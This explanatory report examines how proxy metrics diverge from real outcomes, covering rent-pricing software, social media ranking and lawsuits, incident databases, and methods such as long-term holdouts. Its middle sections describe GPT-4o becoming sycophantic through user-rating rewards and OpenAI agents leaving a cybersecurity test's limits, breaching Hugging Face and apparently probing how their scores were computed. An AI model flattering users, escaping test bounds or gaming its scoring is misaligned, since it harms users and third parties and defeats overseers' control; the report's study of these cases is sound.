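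The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025. The software may no longer use competitors' private data when it sets rents, and any private data used to train RealPage's models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that the settlement included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing. A judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), but North Carolina's own case against the company continued (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

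In October 2026 another judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The renters' claims against those landlords therefore ended without a trial, which might have established how much the software raised rents.

The terms announced by the Justice Department restrict how competitors share data and align prices, because antitrust law covers that conduct. None of them stops software from maximising a landlord's revenue. Antitrust law is itself unsettled, and Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* describes a growing split between federal appeals courts over when using a shared pricing tool is illegal.

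### An employee with copies

Facebook's problems with "meaningful social interactions" became public because Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal* and to the US financial regulator, the SEC, as evidence that Facebook had misled investors. Facebook's data scientists had already done the research, so outsiders did not have to build a baseline or obtain anyone's viewing history.

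A leak of this kind requires an employee who can find the research, understands it and will risk her career to publish it. The company must also have done the research. If nobody at the video company had ever compared the sleep of people on the old and new rankings, an employee could read all its files without learning of the extra insomnia.

### What lawsuits force into the open

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The plaintiffs in the social media addiction cases obtained Meta's internal research this way, including the messages about Project Mercury. Lawsuits can also produce a decision about one person's injury, which a population study cannot.

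The first such decision came in Los Angeles in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that using YouTube from age six and Instagram from age nine had led to addiction and contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury, which was not unanimous, found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed and operated their platforms negligently and failed to warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

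A relative risk like the 1.08 from Facebook's arrival at colleges would not have shown that an app had probably caused Kaley's depression. But her jury heard about her own history, and the test was whether her lawyers had proved that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm. Social media did not have to be the only cause, or even the main one.

Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued it was closer to television than to social media. It also said she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for an average of one minute a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. That figure is a serious objection to her claim about infinite scrolling on YouTube, though her lawyers also criticised autoplay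 and notifications.

The $6 million verdict could still be overturned on appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn it in June, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta then appealed, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported on 11 July. YouTube had also appealed by 15 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The case is a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what many similar claims are worth, so the appeals matter for those claims too.

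The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state child exploitation laws. That case has less to do with what a ranking system maximises. The Los Angeles jurors had to disregard the content that Kaley saw and consider only the design of the apps, but even they did not decide whether engagement was a bad proxy for what users wanted.

Discovery depends on plaintiffs who can pay for years of litigation, or lawyers who will work for a share of any payout. Kaley sued in 2023 and waited until 2026 for a verdict. Defendants can also settle, as TikTok and Snap did before her trial, so the jury never ruled on their products.

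### Audits from outside

Researchers can also investigate a recommender without the company's help, for example by setting up fake accounts that follow a script and recording what the software recommends to them. This can show that an account that lingers on weight-loss videos soon sees more of them, but it cannot show whether real users lose sleep or like what they watch.

Audits with real users come closer to measuring the outcome. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 YouTube users to install a browser extension. The extension collected their recommendations and added a button for rejecting a video. For some users, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "not interested", while for a control group it sent nothing.

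Mozilla then counted how often YouTube went on to recommend similar videos. "Not interested" prevented only 11% of these unwanted recommendations, and the most effective signal, "don't recommend channel", prevented 43%. YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to block whole topics.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared a proxy, engagement, with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they showed 806 Twitter users two sets of posts, one chosen for them by the site's engagement-based ranking and one from a chronological feed. Anger appeared in 62% of the political posts chosen by the ranking, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose.

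This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, although only for political posts. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because participants judged posts shortly after seeing them.

Data donation requires less software. European privacy law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can pass on to researchers. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou and colleagues (2024) used this method to collect 9.2 million recommendations from 347 TikTok users. They found that average daily use increased the longer people had been on the app.

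TikTok could report the same trend as a success. To learn whether it was harmful, the researchers would also have needed data on users' sleep or satisfaction, and some idea of how those users would have fared with a different feed. People who volunteer their data may differ from other users.

Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act for internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A national regulator checks that the researchers are independent and can keep the data secure, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

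The data can include what individual users saw and the results of experiments on new features. For the video app, this would include the experiment in which watch time rose by 5%. Researchers could learn which users got the new ranking and, if privacy rules and the company's records allowed it, survey users with and without it about their sleep. They would have to run the survey before everyone had spent months on the new ranking, because after that there would be no unexposed group for comparison.

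Companies may resist giving researchers access to data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Researchers' right to internal data is also too new to have produced much evidence. It covers only very large platforms and search engines, so it would not have helped anyone investigate a hospital's risk score or a landlord's pricing software.

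### How long discovery took

Discovery lag is the time from a system's deployment, or the start of harm, to the first public evidence of harm. The table measures it from the earliest known use of each system.

| System | In use from | First internal evidence | First public evidence | Discovery lag | Entry in the AIID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | 2013 or earlier | None known before the study | January 2019 | At least 5 years | Yes, dated 24 October 2019 |
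| YieldStar | 2006 or earlier | 2006, when more tenants left | October 2022 | About 16 years | Yes, dated 1 September 2016 |
| Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | September 2021 | 3 years 8 months | Yes, as a 2021 press report |
| Instagram's ranked feed | 2016 | 2019 | September 2021 | About 5 years | Not established |

Several of these dates are debatable. The first public evidence about the health-risk score is a conference version of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), which appeared nine months before the article that received wide press coverage. Counting Camden's remarks to the trade magazine as public evidence would make YieldStar's lag much shorter.

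Instagram's lag is the least certain. A British survey in 2017 ranked Instagram the worst of five platforms for young people's mental health. If the survey counts as evidence of harm, the lag falls from five years to one. But a survey of opinions could not show that Instagram caused the harm, or that its ranking of posts did.

Incident dates in the AI Incident Database (AIID) are a poor guide to these lags. The AIID dates the health-risk score to the day the study appeared in *Science*, although patients had been missing out on extra care for years. It dates the start of the case involving RealPage's YieldStar software (*Incident 376*) to September 2016, possibly because ProPublica reported that, according to a trade group, use of pricing software began to reach "critical mass" around then. Subtracting each incident date from the date of the earliest press report would give a lag of about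 zero for the health-risk score and six years for YieldStar.

Neither record shows when editors added it, so readers cannot tell how long the database took to pick up the news. The AI Incident Database also splits its account of RealPage across several records, including *Incident 894*, which is about Canadian landlords. *AI-Driven Rent Price Fixing Sparks DOJ Lawsuit Against Major Landlords* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, describes the lawsuit against the six landlords and is dated January 2025, more than two years after ProPublica's investigation.

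### What the discoveries had in common

Researchers found the harm in the health-risk case by linking each person's score to that person's health. The Twitter audit similarly asked the people who saw the posts what they thought of them. The Facebook leak and the addiction lawsuits relied on research the company had already done, which an employee disclosed in the first case and courts ordered released in the second. ProPublica had neither individual-level data nor a court order, but it could draw on statements by executives who were proud of their results. Government lawyers later obtained more of RealPage's internal statements.

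Each discovery also depended on luck. Obermeyer and colleagues found a hospital that would share its records, and the software failed Black patients more often than white ones, which gave the researchers two groups to compare. Haugen worked at a company that surveyed its users and let many employees read the results.

The harm from the video app would be hard to uncover in any of these ways. The company has no internal study of sleep that an employee could leak or a court could obtain. An executive might boast about the extra watch time but would have no insomnia figures to reveal. A request under the Digital Services Act looks most promising, provided the app has enough users in Europe and someone thinks to ask about sleep.

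The known cases therefore include only harms that someone had enough access to find, and their discovery lags are probably shorter than is typical. Suppose ten systems began to cause harm in 2016, and four of them came to light after two, four, six and eight years. The average lag of these four is five years, and nobody could tell from studying them that the other six exist. Those six have already gone undetected for ten years, so the average for all ten will be at least eight years.

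## Two failures that were reported within weeks

Two cases became public much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it and explained how the training had gone wrong. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools, disclosed a break-in three days after it ended, and OpenAI soon said that its AI agents were responsible. In both cases a score was used as a proxy for something harder to measure, although the second case fits the definition of a proxy optimisation failure only loosely.

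### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users immediately complained of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025).

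OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause. During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

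An invented example shows how this can happen. A candid answer about a bad business idea scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores higher overall. At 40%, it scores 7.2 and the candid answer scores 6.8, so the training favours flattery.

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Four employees told The New York Times that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on it, and the test could miss much the same problems as the training.

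Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although a rival, Anthropic, had developed one in 2022. Managers had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' impressions, and released the update. OpenAI later described that decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published its fuller account on 2 May, one week after the release. The programmer Simon Willison compared it to "a good outage postmortem" (Willison, 2025), the kind of report that Cloudflare wrote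 about its oversized file.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and describe their known limitations. None of these commitments involved reporting to a regulator or an incident database.

Employees told The New York Times that OpenAI had also used an automated tool to assess whether people liked their conversations, and that the tool sometimes counted the chatbot's expressions of emotional closeness as a good sign. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions this tool.

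### The harm that took longer to emerge

The rollback did not remove the sycophancy completely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic (VentureBeat, 2025), and the March version was one of them.

OpenAI had other warnings. In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. That month, OpenAI and MIT published research in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may harm people, or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, and some staff considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. At the time, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud and foreign influence operations but did not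 search conversations for signs of distress.

The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits by the time the newspaper's article appeared.

In a complaint filed on 1 July 2026, Michael Lines alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his religious delusions before he attempted suicide. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* dates the attempt to 28 March 2025, about 15 months before the complaint. The attempt also came four weeks before the withdrawn April update, so that update cannot explain this case.

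The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard regards the April release as a turning point. The Decoder reports that he saw a dramatic rise in accounts of chatbot-related delusions from that month, and that monthly views of his 2023 article on the subject rose from about 100 to over 1,300. But page views measure interest in the subject, and publicity about sycophancy could have led more people to recognise a problem they or their relatives already had. The update was also fully live for only about three days before the rollback began.

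After the first of these death lawsuits, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer.

OpenAI then examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not show how many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, but if ChatGPT caused even one case in a hundred, that would be 5,600 people.

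The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits may well be a sign of usefulness, but they can also result from dependence.

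### What the databases recorded

The AI Incident Database (AIID) does not seem to have added an entry for the GPT-4o update soon after OpenAI explained what went wrong. Atherton's roundup for April and May 2025 lists 83 new incidents, and the update is not among them. One that is listed involves a customer-support chatbot that invented a login policy and led people to cancel their subscriptions. The editors often add older events later, so the update may have an entry by now. A likely reason for its absence from the roundup is that OpenAI described a bad tendency and possible risks to mental health, but did not identify anyone the update had harmed.

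The people who were harmed appear in other records. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), *Incident 1106* groups cases from March to June 2025 in which chatbots allegedly reinforced delusions. It is dated 13 June, although one of the people it describes died in April. *Incident 1253*, on mental health crises among ChatGPT users at large, is dated 27 October 2025, the day OpenAI released its estimates. The AIID does not usually treat aggregate claims this way, so its editors may accept a rate when the company itself publishes it and reporters can name some of the people affected.

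Both records have the machine-assigned label "Overreliance and unsafe use", which puts the focus on how people used the chatbot. Neither description mentions the reward signals, the A/B test or the update. A researcher could find the objective only by opening the sources, which for Incident 1253 include the New York Times investigation.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, also appears to have no entry for the update itself. It has separate entries for later developments:

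- OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers seven lawsuits in November 2025.
- OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) covers GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, when there were eight.
- OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) covers studies of several companies' chatbots in April 2026 and calls the problem systemic.

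The faulty update therefore became public within days, while the possible injuries from the same product's sycophancy, which would have built up more slowly, came to light over months through journalists and lawyers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face reached the databases much faster. It lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company's monitoring software flagged it, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, although it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity skills.

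The AI Incident Database (AIID) had a record by 24 July, the date of its Japanese version, *インシデント 1604*. The English version, *Incident 1604*, describes models that left the test's intended limits and compromised another company's infrastructure. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, attributes the hacking to the system's "malfunction and unauthorized use". Both entries accurately record the event as a security breach.

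The possible role of a proxy became public a month later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They reported their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test calculated their scores, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

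A test score is a proxy for skill, and a system that studies the scoring instead of doing the task may be pursuing the proxy. But a system can learn how a scorer works without getting a higher score, and the damage to Hugging Face came from the intrusion. The case is therefore best described as a malfunction in which a proxy may have played a part. Even that is uncertain, because the investigation was short and, according to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

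Finding the underlying cause would take far more access than recording the breach did. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models, interview staff, search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. A database editor can't do any of this, but doesn't need to in order to describe the breach accurately.

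### What made these failures reportable

Four features may explain why these failures were reported so quickly: a dated version change, a quick reversal that let people compare behaviour before and after, symptoms visible in single outputs, and a violation of a third party's boundaries. The two cases also suggest a fifth, that the system broke an existing rule. The table compares these cases with two that were reported slowly.

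| Feature | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face breach | Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" | Health-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated version change | Yes | No, but the breach had a date | Yes | None known |
| Quick reversal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Symptom visible in a single output or action | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Boundary crossed against a third party | No | Yes | No | No |
| Existing rule broken | Yes, on sycophancy | Yes, on the limits of the test | None known | None known |

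Quick reporting does not require a dated version change, and having one does not guarantee it. Reporting of the breach did not depend on one, and Facebook's new metric had a public launch date, yet its harm took years to come to light. A date helps people connect a change with its effects only if they have noticed the effects.

Users complained about the sycophancy before the quick reversal, so the reversal cannot have alerted anyone to it. It may have made OpenAI more willing to explain itself, because the company could describe a mistake it had already corrected, whereas Facebook would have had to criticise a ranking it was still using. But the rollback was a poor test of the harm, because both versions were sycophantic and a few days is too short to detect a change in users' mental health.

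A failure also doesn't have to breach a third party's systems to be reported quickly, as the GPT-4o case shows, but the breach probably helped in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had its own alarms and nothing to gain from OpenAI's test scores. According to the OECD, OpenAI did not notice the breach for days. An outside victim does not share the developer's reasons for staying quiet, but most people harmed by a feed or a risk score have no comparable way to detect the harm.

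Both of the quickly reported failures had symptoms that people could recognise without a baseline. A user could see from one absurd compliment that GPT-4o was flattering her, and could post a screenshot of it. Nobody could tell just from looking at the divisive BuzzFeed list that went viral on Facebook that the ranking had made it spread. Even visible symptoms do not guarantee a quick report. Users could also see the March version's flattery in single answers, but OpenAI published its explanation only after the more extreme April release.

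The fifth feature may explain why both cases were easy to describe as failures. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the deployed model clearly had different goals from those OpenAI wanted. The update scored better on its proxy but broke a written rule, so it was a malfunction as well as a proxy optimisation failure. If OpenAI had written only that ChatGPT should please its users, staff would have found it harder to call the result a fault.

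If either case lacks a feature, that feature is not necessary for a prompt report. But two cases cannot show that visible symptoms or a broken rule will lead to a prompt report, or how much each contributes. Both cases involve OpenAI, which journalists watch closely, and similar failures at a less prominent developer might have attracted no attention. Because the cases were chosen for coming to light quickly, the comparison also leaves out any company that quietly withdrew a similar update.

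## Comparing proxy with outcome: divergence monitoring and long-term holdouts

No single recommendation would reveal the extra insomnia, so the video company would have to measure how the new ranking affects sleep as well as watch time. If the proxy improves while the intended outcome does not, the company has found a divergence. The most direct way to find one is a long-running holdout.

### How the comparison works

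The video company could do this in five steps:

1. Choose an outcome measure that the ranking does not optimise, such as a short sleep questionnaire, and fix it before anyone sees the results.
2. Randomly choose 1% of users as a holdout, and leave them on the old ranking when everyone else gets the new one.
3. Wait several months, then send the questionnaire to the holdout and to an equally large random sample of other users.
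4. Estimate the new ranking's effect on watch time and on insomnia.
5. Flag a divergence if watch time has risen and the 95% confidence interval for the effect on insomnia lies wholly on the harmful side of zero.

Both effects are differences between the groups:

effect on proxy = average watch time on the new ranking − average watch time in the holdout

effect on outcome = p₁ − p₀

Here p₁ is the share of people with insomnia among the n₁ who answer from the new ranking, and p₀ is the share among the n₀ who answer from the holdout. The confidence interval for the effect on insomnia is:

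(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]

If 100,000 people answer in each group and the rates are 10.4% and 10%, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.67 percentage points. It excludes zero, so the company would flag a divergence without having to know which users the ranking had harmed.

Both groups keep using the app, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ranking, whereas experiments that pay people to leave a platform measure the effect of the whole platform. Users also do not know which ranking they have, so they cannot report better sleep merely because they expect it. Meta objected that such expectations had biased the results of its own Project Mercury.

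The fifth step catches outcomes that worsen but not those that stagnate. An interval that includes zero could mean that sleep has not changed or that too few people answered. To show stagnation, the company would need an interval narrow enough to rule out any improvement worth having.

### How many people have to answer

Small effects require large surveys. With two equal groups, the number of answers needed in each is approximately:

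n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the given size. For rates of 10.4% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.183 / 0.000016, or about 90,000 answers per group.

A 1% holdout of the app's 50 million users contains 500,000 people, so a 20% response rate would be enough. The table shows the effect of lower response rates.

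| Response rate | Answers per group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 10.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100,000 | 0.38 points (190,000 cases) | 84% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 0.54 points (270,000 cases) | 55% |
| 5% | 25,000 | 0.76 points (380,000 cases) | 31% |

At a 5% response rate, the company would probably detect no effect. A typical confidence interval would run from −0.13 to 0.93 points, which is compatible with more than twice the actual harm, but a manager who saw only the null result might conclude that the ranking does not affect sleep. Anyone who publishes a result like this should therefore include the interval.

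Surveying more people on the new ranking would not solve the problem. Even with unlimited answers from them, a survey with only 25,000 answers from the holdout could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.53 points. A 4% holdout would work, because a 5% response rate would then produce 100,000 answers.

The cost is modest compared with the gain in the earlier example, where the new ranking was worth $50 million a year in advertising. A 1% holdout would cost about $500,000 a year in lost advertising revenue, plus the price of the survey.

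The company can need far fewer answers if it knows which users to ask. If all the extra insomnia in the example occurs among people who watch after midnight, their rate rises from 10% to 50%, and a few dozen answers from such viewers in each group would be more than enough. The company would have to identify these viewers from their habits before the launch, because the new ranking may keep people up past midnight. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to score a proxy's reliability and detect the segments of users for whom it fails.

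However, checking many outcomes makes false alarms more likely. If a change affects none of 22 independent outcomes, each still has a 2.5% chance of producing an interval wholly on the harmful side, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. The company can require stronger evidence for each outcome, but it would then need more answers.

### What platforms already test

Large platforms have most of the necessary tools. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It found that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. Experiments typically last three days to three months, but at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

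Google's search advertising team developed one of the best-documented designs for long tests. Showing more ads brings in more money at first, but people who see too many poor ads may learn to ignore them. To measure this learning, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*) needed to separate it from the immediate effect of seeing different ads.

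They did this by adding a "post-period" in which both groups, after months of different treatment, saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in their behaviour had to come from past exposure. The drawback was that they had to wait until the end for results.

Their second design gave results along the way. Each day, Google gave a fresh random group the new treatment for that day only and compared it with a group that had received it continuously. Both groups saw the same version on the day of the comparison but differed in their history. (Google actually randomised cookies, the small files that identify a browser, rather than people.)

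Treatments usually lasted about three months. Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click changed with the quality of the ads they had seen, and gradually approached a new level. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. The team reported that the cut benefited users and the business.

Google was therefore willing to give up a gain in a short-run proxy when a long experiment showed that the proxy was misleading. But both the proxy and the outcome were commercial, so Google stood to benefit from acting on the result, whereas the video company might not benefit from preventing insomnia.

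In other long experiments, effects have changed direction. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it had classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's level by three months.

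The workshop participants considered such reversals rare and thought they were overrepresented in publications because they are interesting. The participants have seen many unpublished experiments, so their opinion deserves weight. But Sigerson and colleagues also say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and the long-run outcomes they discuss are mostly business ones. For example, a short-term rise in watch time may reliably predict a long-term rise but provide no information about viewers' sleep.

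### Predicting the long run from the short run

Companies do not want to wait months for every decision, so many use a surrogate index, a prediction of a long-run outcome based on short-run measures. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the approach in a paper that appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. A simple version is:

predicted long-run outcome = β₀ + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …

Each S is a short-run measure, such as viewing on a particular day, and analysts estimate the βs from past data. They then compare the average prediction between the two groups of a new experiment. This gives the correct long-run effect only if the short-run measures capture every route by which the change affects the outcome and analysts have correctly estimated how those measures affect the outcome.

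*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports a Netflix test of the surrogate index on 200 past experiments with 1,098 treatment groups. The test used 14 days of data to predict a metric's average over 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data in about 95% of cases.

That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. About 79% of the full results were not statistically significant, so always reporting no effect would have matched them 79% of the time. The 63-day average also included the first 14 days, which builds in some agreement.

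Of the changes Netflix would have approved using the index, 79% also passed on the full data. It would have approved 65% of all the changes that passed on the full data, and none that the full data showed to be significantly harmful to the metric. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Netflix could gain more by running extra short tests than it would lose through these errors.

Netflix later used past experiments to develop another proxy metric. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix checked the metric on 123 old tests aimed at improving engagement and had since calculated it for 257 tests. This careful work on choosing a proxy does not test whether the long-run metric is itself good for subscribers.

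The video company could build a surrogate index for insomnia instead. It would run one long holdout with a sleep survey, learn how late-night viewing affects insomnia, and then use late-night viewing to judge each later change within two weeks. The danger is that the surrogate could give the wrong sign for the long-run effect, which is called the surrogate paradox.

Suppose that every ten minutes of late-night viewing raises the insomnia rate by 0.2 points. Engineers stop autoplay at midnight, which cuts late-night viewing by ten minutes, but they also add notifications that wake people at three in the morning. The index predicts that insomnia will fall by 0.2 points. If the notifications raise it by 0.5 points, insomnia rises by 0.3 points overall. The index's prediction correctly included the effect of reduced viewing but could not include the effect of the notifications, which disturb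 sleep in a different way.

The index can also be wrong from the start. People who already have insomnia may watch late because they cannot sleep, so ordinary records could make late viewing look more harmful than it is. For this reason, workshop participants preferred indices based on experiments, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to build them. In a 21-month study of advertising on the music service Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary records sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

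### Asking users

Surveys can measure things that activity logs cannot. In the Twitter audit described earlier, Milli and colleagues asked people, for each post they were shown, whether they wanted to see posts like it. Twitter had already found in internal experiments that its engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did.

Overall, users rated the posts chosen by the ranking slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political posts it chose lower than the chronological political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. Both differences were statistically significant. A company that looked only at the overall rating would miss the divergence on political posts.

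Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked posts by users' stated preferences. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, mostly because it removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want posts that worsen political hostility, so a company that cares about hostility has to measure it separately.

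Researchers can also follow users for longer. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a third that reduced the influence of extreme users. The team surveyed participants every week and found that the third feed cut exposure to toxic posts while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. This suggests that platforms could adopt at least one alternative objective without making the product less pleasant.

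Meta has gone further than most companies are known to have in combining a harm survey with a holdout. Its 2021 Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey covered 22 problems, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances and feeling worse because of other people's posts. A presentation by Instagram (2024), made public as a court exhibit, shows that researchers surveyed both ordinary users and a holdout that had not received the well-being team's recent changes.

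The team planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Fewer ordinary users than holdout users reported disturbing violent images or trouble posting, but more reported worries about how Instagram used their data. The results were the same whether or not the team corrected for the number of comparisons. A holdout survey can therefore find both harms and benefits from the same set of changes.

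The holdout was still unsuited to finding a proxy optimisation failure, because it tested safety and well-being work rather than a change that raised engagement. But the researchers also planned to use logs of users' sessions and time spent, so Meta had the tools to compare engagement with reported harm. It would only have needed to apply them to a ranking change.

The sample would also have been too small to detect an effect the size of the one in the video-app example. Almost 240,000 people took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, an account by the campaign group CCDH. Each person answered questions about only five of the 22 problems, which works out at roughly 55,000 answers per question, well short of the 180,000 needed to detect a rise from 10% to 10.4%.

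Surveys can nevertheless find far more harm than user reports do. In October 2021, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who worked on the survey as a consultant, wrote in an email to Mark Zuckerberg that 51% of users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days (Béjar, 2023, in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*). Only 1% of those users reported it, and Instagram removed the content in 2% of the reported cases, which is two removals for every 10,000 people with a bad experience.

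Meta publicly emphasises "prevalence", the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules. CCDH contrasts Facebook's 0.05% prevalence for hate speech with the 25.3% of surveyed Instagram users who said they had seen hate in the past week. These figures can easily both be right. If hate speech made up 0.05% of views and was spread evenly, someone who viewed 1,000 posts in a week would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one hateful post. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as hate, so their answers included posts that Meta's rules allowed.

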